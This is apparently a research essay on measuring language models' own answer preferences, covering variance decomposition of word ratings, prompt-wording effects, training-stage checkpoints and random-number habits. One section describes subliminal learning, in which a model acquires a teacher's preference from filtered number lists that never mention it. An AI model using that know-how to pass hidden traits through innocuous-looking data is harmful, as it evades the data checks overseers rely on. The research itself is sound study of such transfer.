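*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of prompt language from that of stated nationality. Its prompts are in English or the user's native language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". If a model gives the same answers in both languages when the user names a country, it is responding mainly to the country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) combines four societies with four survey languages to test whether the extra variation from local-language prompts makes a model's estimates of each society more accurate.

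Both designs still have the problem of wording unless each language has several versions of the request. A researcher could write five versions in English and five in Hindi, then run each one after a statement that the user is from India, after a statement that the user is from Canada, and with no statement before it. With 100 draws per combination, each model would give 3,000 one-word answers.

| Explanation | Expected result |
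|---|---|
| Translation | Versions within a language differ about as much as the two languages do |
| Training text | Answers follow the language, whichever country the user names |
| Cultural adaptation | Answers follow the country, whichever language the user writes in |

The prompt should ask for a number in digits, at least at first, so that the answers don't need translating. Asking for replies in a fixed language would introduce an effect of its own. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, paired English and Norwegian prompts with replies in each language. English replies were 37% shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian, and Norwegian replies were 41% shorter when the prompt was in English. Since both mismatched combinations gave shorter replies, the likely cause is the mismatch rather than anything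 particular to either language.

Even if a model's answers change with the language of the question, that wouldn't prove that the training text is responsible. The model might assume that someone writing in Hindi wants an Indian answer, even if that person has said they are from Canada. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a small model, one on text originally written in Hindi and the other on English text translated into Hindi. If the two then gave different answers to the same Hindi prompts, the difference would have to come from their training text.

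## Separating a model's own pattern from consensus, bias and noise

Two models may answer a question differently because of chance, because one has a general habit such as favouring high numbers, or because they respond differently to that particular question. Only the last is a pattern of the model's own. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) separates the three using numerical ratings of words, which are easier to average and subtract than word associations.

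Ten openly available models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, rated 107,083 English words on 14 scales taken from studies of people. The scales included how exciting or calming a word is (arousal), how positive or negative it is (valence), how masculine or feminine, how funny, how concrete, and how strongly it relates to each of five senses. Every model rated every word five times on each scale at temperature 1, in a new conversation each time, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

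### The parts of a rating

If yᵢⱼₖ is the k-th rating of word i by model j, then

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The mean of all ratings on the scale |
| τᵢ | The word effect: how far the models together rate word i above or below that mean |
| βⱼ | The model's general lean: how high or low its ratings are on average |
| ιᵢⱼ | Idiosyncrasy: how far model j's ratings of word i consistently differ from what the first three terms predict |
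| εᵢⱼₖ | The residual, which changes from one repetition to the next |

Suppose model A rates *lantern* 7 and *wolf* 3, while model B rates both words 5. Each model's average is 5, so neither has a general lean. The average rating is 6 for *lantern* and 4 for *wolf*, so the word effects are +1 and −1. If only these effects mattered, both models would rate *lantern* 6 and *wolf* 4. Model A's deviations are therefore +1 and −1, and model B's are −1 and +1. A questionnaire that added up each model's ratings would give both models the same score of 10.

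This is a crossed random-effects model, where "crossed" means that every language model rates every word. The analysis treats the word effects, leans and idiosyncrasies as random draws from bell curves and estimates how much each kind varies. These variances add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a percentage of it.

With only one rating per word, nobody could tell whether model A's +1 for *lantern* was idiosyncrasy or noise. If A's five ratings were 7, 7, 6, 8 and 7, their average would still be 7 and the deviation would look real. If they were 7, 4, 6, 5 and 8, the average would be 6, exactly what the other terms predict. The spread among repetitions gives the size of the noise, and averaging n repetitions divides the noise variance by n. The reliability of a measured deviation is therefore

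σ²(ι) / [σ²(ι) + σ²(ε)/n].

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had nine language models answer 497 ordinary user prompts five times each, and used a statistical model of people's preferences to score how much the average user would like each answer. The prompt explained 44% of the variance in scores, the language model 7.4%, the interaction between the two 24%, and differences between repeated answers 25%. One answer measured a language model's particular strength on a prompt with a reliability of only .48. Five answers would raise this to .82.

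Psychologists use the same method to separate private taste from shared taste. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, the combination of person and picture explained 46.5% of the variance for paintings and 25.7% for faces. These preferences lasted a week, but five repetitions in one run cannot show whether a language model's preferences last that long.

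### How much is idiosyncratic?

On average over the 14 scales, the word effects that all models share explained 32.1% of the variance in ratings, and idiosyncrasy explained 16.9%. General leans and noise made up the other 51%.

| Scale | Idiosyncrasy, as a share of variance |
|---|---|
| Gender association | 34.0% |
| Arousal | 22.6% |
| Five senses (average) | 14.3% |
| Valence | 4.8% |

So the models largely agree about which words are positive, but much less about which are masculine. However, each percentage is a share of that scale's own variance, so a scale on which most words get similar ratings could have a high percentage even if the models differ by only a fraction of a point.

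Separating out the general lean also matters in personality tests. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, which Wulff co-wrote, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire in which some items describe the opposite of a trait. A sociable respondent should agree with "sociable" items and disagree with "unsociable" ones, but models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other too. This tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

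*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight recent models repeatedly about 119 positions. Models disagreed with themselves 13% of the time and with each other 22% of the time, so the differences between them are more than noise. But some of the gap could come from models that tend to agree with any statement, which this comparison would miss.

### Two checks

Kriegmair and Wulff first checked whether their method would find idiosyncrasy where there was none. For each scale, they simulated 100 sets of ratings with the same word effects, leans and noise as the real data but no idiosyncrasy, and analysed them in the same way. The estimated share of variance due to idiosyncrasy never exceeded 0.033% in the simulated data, compared with at least 4.8% in the real data.

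This rules out sampling noise, but it is an easy test to pass. With about 5.4 million ratings per scale, almost any consistent difference between models would exceed the simulated values, whatever its cause.

In the second, more informative check, Kriegmair and Wulff tried to predict each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations for the same words on the other 13. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits the size of the coefficients, and tested it on words left out of the fitting. Then they repeated the prediction using the other models' deviations on those 13 scales, one model at a time. If a model's own deviations explained 10% of the variance and other models' explained 4% on average, the ratio of the two would be 2.5.

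The average ratio was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.74 to 3.43, so a model that rates a word unusually on one scale tends to rate it unusually on others, in a way particular to that model. The raw ratings gave ratios of only 1.16 to 1.49, because they mostly reflect what the models share. The ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions are, since 2% against 1% gives the same ratio as 60% against 30%.

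Some of this consistency may reflect knowledge rather than anything like character. The list of 107,083 words includes many rare ones, and if a model mistakes a rare word for another, its ratings could be odd on all 14 scales. Repeating the analysis with only common words would show how much such errors contribute to the consistency.

### Stretched and reversed scales

Another possible explanation for the *lantern* and *wolf* example is that both models place *lantern* above *wolf*, but B keeps to the middle of the scale and rounds both ratings to 5. The equation accounts for a model rating everything higher or lower than the others, but not for it spreading its ratings more widely or narrowly, so it treats differences in spread as idiosyncrasy.

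A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each model multiplies the shared word effects by its own factor, and the factors average 1. The false idiosyncrasy is then the variance of the factors times the shared variance. Factors with a standard deviation of 0.3 would produce 0.09 × 32.1%, or about 2.9% of the total variance. Producing the full 16.9% would require a standard deviation of about 0.73, with some models spreading their ratings six times as widely as others, which seems unlikely.

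A model that reversed a scale would have a much larger effect. If nine models agreed perfectly and a tenth reversed the scale, the estimated idiosyncrasy would be two thirds as large as the shared variance. The arousal scale is easy to reverse, because 1 means excited and 9 means calm, and it has the second-highest idiosyncrasy. A reversed model's ratings would correlate negatively with people's on that scale. Kriegmair and Wulff report that each model's average correlation with human ratings was between .48 and .67, but an average over 14 scales could hide one reversal.

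Neither problem explains the results of the prediction check well. If every model's deviations were just a stretched, compressed or reversed version of the shared ratings, another model's deviations would generally predict them about as well as the model's own, and the ratios would be close to 1.

### One wording per scale

Each scale had only one prompt. If a model responds to *wolf* in an unusual way only under that exact wording, the response will recur in all five repetitions and count as idiosyncrasy. More repetitions would make the measurement more precise but would not separate the effect of the wording from the model's own pattern.

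A prompt may also mean different things to different models. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that asking a model for a word's "familiarity" assumes it understands that term as the researcher does, and recommends comparing prompts. The same could apply to "humorous" or "masculine".

Other studies suggest that wording can change the differences between models even when it hardly changes the average. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether chatbot replies were safe. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average score, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. The same wording affected the judges differently, perhaps making one stricter and another more lenient.

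*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), a small study, reports the most pessimistic figure. It measured models' preferences among 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, using five methods, including forced choices and exchange rates, with five repetitions of each. Only 12.4% of the variance between models' preferences was common to the methods, and the rest depended on the method. Hung estimates that measuring a model's ranking with a reliability of .80 would take about 38 methods.

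If Hung's proportion held for the word ratings, idiosyncrasy would fall from 16.9% to about 2%. That is probably far too low, because a forced choice and an exchange rate are much less alike than two wordings of a rating scale. Hung's main analysis covers only five models, because three others, including Claude, gave too many unscorable answers.

The prediction check partly guards against wording effects, because a quirk of the humour prompt shouldn't affect ratings of concreteness. But most of the prompts share an opening about a psychology experiment, and all require a single number as the answer. The five prompts about the senses are identical except for the sense they name, so predicting smell ratings without using ratings for the other four senses would be a stricter test.

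### New contexts and other behaviour

Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist when the words appear in context. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that they do in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, at least for gender, the scale with the most idiosyncrasy. They asked five models to fill a blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun in sentences about people such as a mechanic and a customer. Two of the models, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b, are also in the word-rating study.

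Without any context, four of the five models' choices correlated with people's gender stereotypes about the role. Kumar and colleagues then preceded the test sentence with one that referred to the *other* person as "he" or "she". This should have been irrelevant, but most of the correlations disappeared, and models tended to repeat the pronoun they had just read. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had less effect. Choosing a pronoun is a different task from rating a word, so a model's ratings might be less affected by context.

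Models' choices also changed in the earlier experiments with news articles and vlogs. Trhlik and colleagues found the same general pattern when models had to answer immediately with a single token, so context can affect choices even without written-out reasoning. It could affect one-word associations in the same way.

It is also unknown whether the idiosyncrasies predict other behaviour. Questionnaires have predicted it poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with 2,500 samples of their writing. Of five traits chosen to suit language models, only verbosity matched. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that models' self-reports poorly predicted what they did in corresponding scenarios. Word ratings might predict behaviour better because they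 don't ask a model to describe itself.

### Adapting the method to free association

Words like *blue* and *wave* can't be subtracted from each other. One solution is to give each answer a number, such as its surprisal or how positive it is, and use the same equation on those numbers. But two models with different unusual answers could then get identical scores.

Comparing whole distributions of answers preserves information about which words a model gave. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to personality questionnaires, measuring distances between models' answer distributions and calculating how much of the variation came from each part of the prompt. In most of the 13 small models, changing the instructions or the option labels (such as 1–5 or A–E) shifted the answers more than rewording the items did. The distance measure relies on the options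 being ordered from "disagree" to "agree". Words have no such order, so they need a measure that works without one, such as entropy.

For a given cue, let Pⱼᵥ be model j's distribution of answers under wording v, let Pⱼ be its average over wordings, and let P be the average over all models. The total entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

H(P) = [H(P) − mean H(Pⱼ)] + [mean H(Pⱼ) − mean H(Pⱼᵥ)] + mean H(Pⱼᵥ).

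The first part is the difference between models, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence extended to more than two distributions. The second is the effect of wording within models, and the third is the variety that remains when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

Suppose model A always answers *sea* with *blue* and model B always answers *wave*, whichever of two wordings is used. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it between models. Now suppose A answers *blue* under the first wording and *wave* under the second, while B does the reverse. The total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from wording. An experimenter who used only the first wording could not tell these cases apart.

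The difference between models still includes general leans. For associations, the most obvious lean is towards common or rare answers. If unrelated models give answer r to cue i with probability pᵢ(r), one can predict model j's probability as

qᵢⱼ(r) = pᵢ(r)^γⱼ / Σₛ pᵢ(s)^γⱼ,

with a single value of γⱼ for all cues. A model that matched this formula with γ = 2 would favour common answers, as if someone had halved the temperature, but it would have no idiosyncrasy. A second correction could handle words that a model overuses for every cue, as Mistral did with *input*. Whatever remains is the model's own pattern for that cue.

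Small samples make distributions look more different than they are. One can allow for this by simulating answers from the predicted probabilities and repeating the analysis, as Kriegmair and Wulff did with ratings. Constant refusal could also be mistaken for perfect stability, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats a model's noise as undefined if the model gives fewer than two valid answers.

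### How large a study?

Extra repetitions are easy to collect but soon stop helping. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models switched between right and wrong answers more often when a question was reworded than when it was repeated verbatim. A fixed number of draws is therefore better spread over many wordings.

Suppose a study measures how often each model answers *sea* with *blue*. Assume that the models' lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, that wording adds differences of 0.2 and the date adds 0.1. The variance of a single yes-or-no draw is at most 0.25. With v wordings, d dates and n draws for each combination, the reliability is

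0.04 / [0.04 + 0.04/v + 0.01/d + 0.25/(vdn)].

| Wordings | Dates | Draws per combination | Total draws | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | .43 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | .72 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | .78 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 150 | .82 |

The assumed values are only illustrative, and estimates from a small pilot study should replace them. Messing recommends such a pilot and shows how much it can save. In the safety study, using three wordings and three judges without repetition cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

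Ten wordings may not be enough for every model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that estimates of which test questions are difficult for a model had a reliability of at most .65 when they used a single version of a prompt. Averaging over 32 versions raised the reliability to at least .85 for models that scored above chance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten versions would give a reliability between about .64 and .95 for those models.

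The wordings should all ask for the same thing in the same format. Requests for JSON or for a word to use in a poem belong in a separate comparison, because a different answer there may be part of the model's pattern. Testing on three dates, at least a month apart, makes sense for models that companies serve online, but one date is enough for an unchanged local copy.

About 200 cues like *frail* rather than *cheddar* would be a reasonable start. Parikh's 96 questions were too few to match individual pairs of models by their rare answers. With 150 draws per cue, each model would give 30,000 answers, and 20 models would give 600,000.

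The researcher could then hold out half of the wordings and one of the dates as a test. After removing the shared answers and general leans, they would check whether a model's pattern in the remaining data predicts its held-out answers better than other models' patterns do.

The number of models is the hardest part of the study to increase. With ten models, the standard error of the estimated variance in their general leans is about 47% of the estimate, no matter how many words they rate. With 20 models it is about 32%, and higher if several come from the same family.

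## Which stage of training fixes the answers

Most companies release only the final version of a model, so outsiders usually can't tell which stage of training produced its answers. But a few developers of open models publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, after each stage. Anyone can ask every checkpoint the same question and see when an answer first appears.

Parikh put the 96 census questions to checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The earliest checkpoint of each is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The others come from the end of supervised fine-tuning, of preference optimisation and of reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times, and Parikh scored the answers against those of the 105 models in the census. The table gives the average surprisal in bits and, in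 brackets, how often the checkpoint gave the most common answer in the census.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

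By far the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for 3.44 bits of the total fall of 3.73 bits in OLMo 3.1. Tülu 3's answers became slightly less conventional after that stage. *The Alignment Tax* places the main loss of variety later, at preference optimisation, but it measures how much one model's answers resemble each other, not how closely they match other models' answers.

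The scores are best compared within a row, because they depend on how the model is run. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran a compressed copy himself and 1.90 bits when he used OpenRouter.

### Learning to answer at all

The fall from 5.88 to 2.44 bits exaggerates how much OLMo 3.1's preferences changed. A base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. When asked to name a tree, it may produce another request instead, and the census scoring counts whatever word it ends on as an unusual answer.

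Parikh therefore also read the probabilities directly, which doesn't require the model to produce an answer. For each category he took about six of the most common census answers and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. This was the top census answer in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance. The base models already leaned towards *oak* and *hammer* before they were trained to answer questions.

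In OLMo 3.1, supervised fine-tuning left this figure at 68%, but the top answer's share of the probability among the six or so candidates rose from 44% to 58%. If the other candidates were equally likely, lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.7 would have the same effect. That change is fairly mild, but the top answer's share of the sampled answers more than doubled. The rest of the increase must come from the model no longer giving malformed answers or rarer words outside the six.

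### Can fine-tuning add a new answer?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by changing the training data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which taught it the form "[topic] is a ...". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five, such as a river for time.

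The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and retrained the model from scratch. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common in the model's answers, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of 100 answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as one comparing time to a sandwich, had no effect, and the model kept answering that time is a river.

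Fine-tuning can teach a model an answer that doesn't fit the base model's tendencies, but this seems to take much more training data than teaching one that does. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify an existing tendency but not introduce a new one. In their follow-up, however, the model learned the implausible metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

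They also found that a base model's answers can look varied or nearly identical depending on the prompt. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might begin a reply, it chose a river 87% of the time. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time, respectively.

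This sensitivity to wording largely disappears with supervised fine-tuning. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die. They started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to pirate talk, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each. The base models' answer distributions varied widely between openings. After supervised fine-tuning, the distributions were almost the same for every opening and closely resembled one the base model had already produced for some opening. Later stages mostly moved more probability onto the numbers this distribution favoured.

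If a disposition has to survive rewording, these answers become dispositions during supervised fine-tuning. But Samanta and colleagues found the matching distribution by searching through all 100 base distributions after the fact. Their result suggests that the base model already contained the later answers, but not that anyone could have predicted which distribution the later answers would match.

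### Where *serendipity* comes in

*Serendipity*, the census's most common answer to "Pick a word", follows a different course from *oak*. Parikh asked each OLMo 3.1 checkpoint for a word 200 times. These are the shares of usable answers that were *serendipity*:

| Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |

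The word appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when it was the top answer, and then became less common. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 never gave it in 50 attempts at any stage, though 50 attempts could easily miss a word with a probability of 2%.

OLMo's developers also publish their training data, so Parikh could search it. *Serendipity* occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. But some of these examples teach the model to use software tools, including one that is supposed to return a random word. The tool's replies are synthetic, and *serendipity* is the most common word in them, appearing 21 times.

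These examples are suggestive, but 21 in two million is a far smaller share than seven sandwiches in a thousand. Parikh calls the link a correlation and proposes training an open base model with and without those examples. Even if they are the cause in OLMo, the finished OLMo 3.1 produces *serendipity* only 2% of the time, so its data can't directly explain why the 105 models in the census produced it 46% of the time.

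### Two DeepSeek models

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always lead to conventional answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 are both built on the DeepSeek V3 base model, but v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in the census and v3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score. In 35 of the 96 categories, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times. v3.2 did so in only seven, and its answers included *Esperanto* for a language and *Charleston* for a dance.

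Most of the gap comes from how broadly the models sample, since it shrinks from 1.62 bits to 0.55 at temperature 0. The two models' most frequent answers differ in 40 categories, but some of those differences are probably due to chance because v3.2's answers are so scattered. An earlier comparison with both models on the same host gave a similar contrast, so the hosting company doesn't explain the gap.

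DeepSeek made v3-0324 by giving the V3 base model new post-training, which included learning from the outputs of its reasoning model R1. It made v3.2 through continued training and a new method of reinforcement learning. The difference between them must have arisen after the base model was trained, though not necessarily in post-training alone. Reinforcement learning changed little in OLMo and Tülu, but those are only three training runs. DeepSeek's results suggest that a different training method can undo much of the uniformity.

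### Number choice before and after tuning

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared base models with their finished, instruction-tuned versions by asking them for a random whole number from 1 up to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The study covers 18 open model lines of up to 8 billion parameters, 15 of which gave usable answers both before and after tuning.

Ansari computed each number's probability instead of estimating it from samples. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of *1* would include every answer that starts with the same digit, such as *17*.

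The distance from an even spread is half the sum of the absolute differences between each number's probability and 1/N, where N is the number of options. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to make all the options equally likely. For numbers up to 30, this distance increased in all 15 pairs. Gemma 3 4B's distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, with nearly all of its probability on 17.

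The tuned models also share some habits. The table gives medians across models for numbers from 1 to 100. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

| Habit | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 1, relative to an average number between the ends | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| Choosing 100, relative to an average number between the ends | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Choosing other multiples of 10, relative to an even spread | 0.92 | 0.00 |
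| Choosing odd numbers, relative to even ones | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Models began avoiding round numbers only after tuning; the base models chose them about as often as chance would predict. The base models already avoided the two ends of the range, and the tuned models almost never chose them. The preference for odd numbers, measured after excluding multiples of five, the two ends and each model's favourite, is weaker and was consistent across models only in the range up to 100.

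Models differ much more in their favourite numbers than in their avoidance of 50. Tuned models mostly agreed on 3 in the range up to 5 and on 7 in the range up to 10, but in the range up to 100, the most common favourite, 42, led in only 13 of 33 tests. Each test paired one model with one form of prompt. A model's favourite large number is therefore a better candidate for a stable default than its avoidance of 50.

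For numbers up to 30, only three of the 15 models kept the same most likely answer after tuning. Tuning therefore does more than sharpen the base model's distribution, which would leave the most likely answer unchanged. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, more than any other number. The tuned version gave 17 almost none and gave 15 a probability of 99%. Ansari concludes that tuning makes a model concentrate on one number, and that this number varies between models in a way the base model doesn't predict.

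This may not contradict Samanta and colleagues, who found the later distribution in the base model, because they searched 100 openings and Ansari used a single prompt for the base models. Several of those models also barely favoured any number, so they had little preference to lose. OLMo 2's top number had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if all numbers were equally likely. Because Ansari compared only base and finished models, the results don't show which stage of post-training introduced the new habits.

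Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied the computation inside finished models. When they asked Qwen3 4B for a number from 1 to 40 in newly worded prompts, switching off a single neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. In a prompt for a number from 1 to 30, increasing the same neuron's activity changed the answer from 17 to 15. A strong preference can thus depend heavily on one small part of the network, but Huang and Liu say that its origin in training remains an open question. Making the same edit in the base model could show whether the neuron already had this effect.

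### Preferences passed on through numbers

A model can also acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a preference for an animal, for example with an instruction saying that it loved owls. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers, removed any reply that referred to the animal, and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than a student trained on lists from a model without the preference.

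In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B chose *cat* in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on ordinary numbers, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats.

The effect isn't universal, though. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with ten animals and confirmed the general effect in Qwen. But students trained on numbers from elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control student did. Ministral 8B barely changed in any version of the experiment. After training, only about half of Qwen's replies about animals were still valid, compared with 99% before.

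Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's list only 53% of the time. But a student trains on 10,000 lists, so a difference that is almost undetectable in one list can add up.

The usual explanation for why numbers can carry a preference for pandas is that the instruction slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities for everything, including numbers. A student that starts with the same parameters can reproduce those shifts most easily by changing in the same direction as the teacher, which also shifts its answers about animals, even if there is no sensible connection between the animal and the numbers.

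Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found support for this by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's parameters. The transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the preference if the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives.

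Researchers had suspected that the teacher and student models must start from the same parameters. In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this isn't strictly necessary. They used small base models whose starting parameters and training data they could vary separately, and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

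| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs but is usually slight, and the last column leaves out the students that didn't exceed the controls. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number.

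On-policy distillation is a more direct form of training and needs less data. The student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A few hundred texts, used repeatedly, transferred about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 did. The method worked for favourite colours and trees as well as animals. A little of the preference still transferred when Tang and colleagues left the names of ten animals out of the comparison.

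### Preferences that nobody chose

Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, as DeepSeek did with R1 and v3-0324. If the older model has a slight preference for *gouda* or 47, the new one may inherit it. Removing every mention of cheese from that output would prevent ordinary imitation, but perhaps not subliminal learning. Closely related models are the most likely to pass on preferences this way, which could be one reason models from the same family share rare answers in the census.

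However, nobody has traced a real model's default to this route. The experiments used teachers with an artificially strong preference, and in the number experiments the students trained only on those teachers' output. A mild preference mixed into millions of examples from many sources might have no effect on a student. Models from one family also share much of their original training text, which is a simpler explanation for their similar answers.

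Rewards can create unintended preferences too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had been training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the reward for good answers happened to favour metaphors with such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI eventually noticed because goblins are conspicuous, whereas a model that came to prefer *mango* to *apple* in the same way would probably go unnoticed.

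## Whether small answers say anything about a model's character

Nobody knows whether Claude Fable 5's preference for *mango* goes along with anything else the model does. To treat such an answer as a sign of character, one would have to show five things:

1. The model gives the same answer when asked again.
2. Most other models answer differently.
3. The answer survives changes of wording, format and task.
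4. Models that answer this way also behave differently in other respects.
5. Training that changes a model's character changes the answer too.

The evidence for *mango* is fairly good on the first three steps, since Fable gives it almost every time in both chat and JSON, and most other models name a different fruit. But these steps show only that Fable has a habit. Someone who always orders tea also has a lasting habit that many people lack, and that doesn't tell you whether they are honest. The last two steps connect the habit to a trait, and researchers have studied them much less.

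### Preferences among numbers, names and cities

Few people care which fruit a model names, but some parents now ask models to help name a baby. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices like this, in which neither option is better. Models chose between pairs of numbers, names or cities. The items were 200 numbers below 1,000, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census, and 199 cities invented by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each item appeared in two pairs, and models saw every pair in both orders with each of 50 wordings of the question. This gives about 20,000 choices per model for each kind of item.

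The table shows how often the chosen option was the one with a given feature, in pairs where only one option had it or had more of it. "Bouba" letters are ones with a soft sound, after the made-up word that people tend to match with round shapes. (They match *kiki* with spiky ones.)

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
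| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Prime number | 64% | 60% | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name with more "bouba" letters | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Name listed first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

Most of these preferences point the same way in all five models, so they fail the second step, as blue does among colours. The preference in the title is also among the weakest. Blumer and colleagues simulated models that ranked the names at random, and one of three such rankings favoured "bouba" letters 58% of the time.

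The largest difference between models is that Haiku tended to choose whichever name came first, regardless of what the names were. This habit didn't extend to cities, where Haiku chose the first option only 51% of the time. GPT-5 Mini had no such tendency with names but chose the *second* city 61% of the time. Both models also seemed to avoid multiples of ten, choosing them in only 37% of the relevant pairs. But when the researchers built pairs that differed in as little else as possible, multiples of ten were chosen far more often than the alternatives, so this apparent dislike may come from other features of the numbers.

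Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 hardly changed any preferences in the three models that allowed it. The wording of the question mattered more. When asked which of two names it "would put first", the model mostly picked the one that came first in the alphabet.

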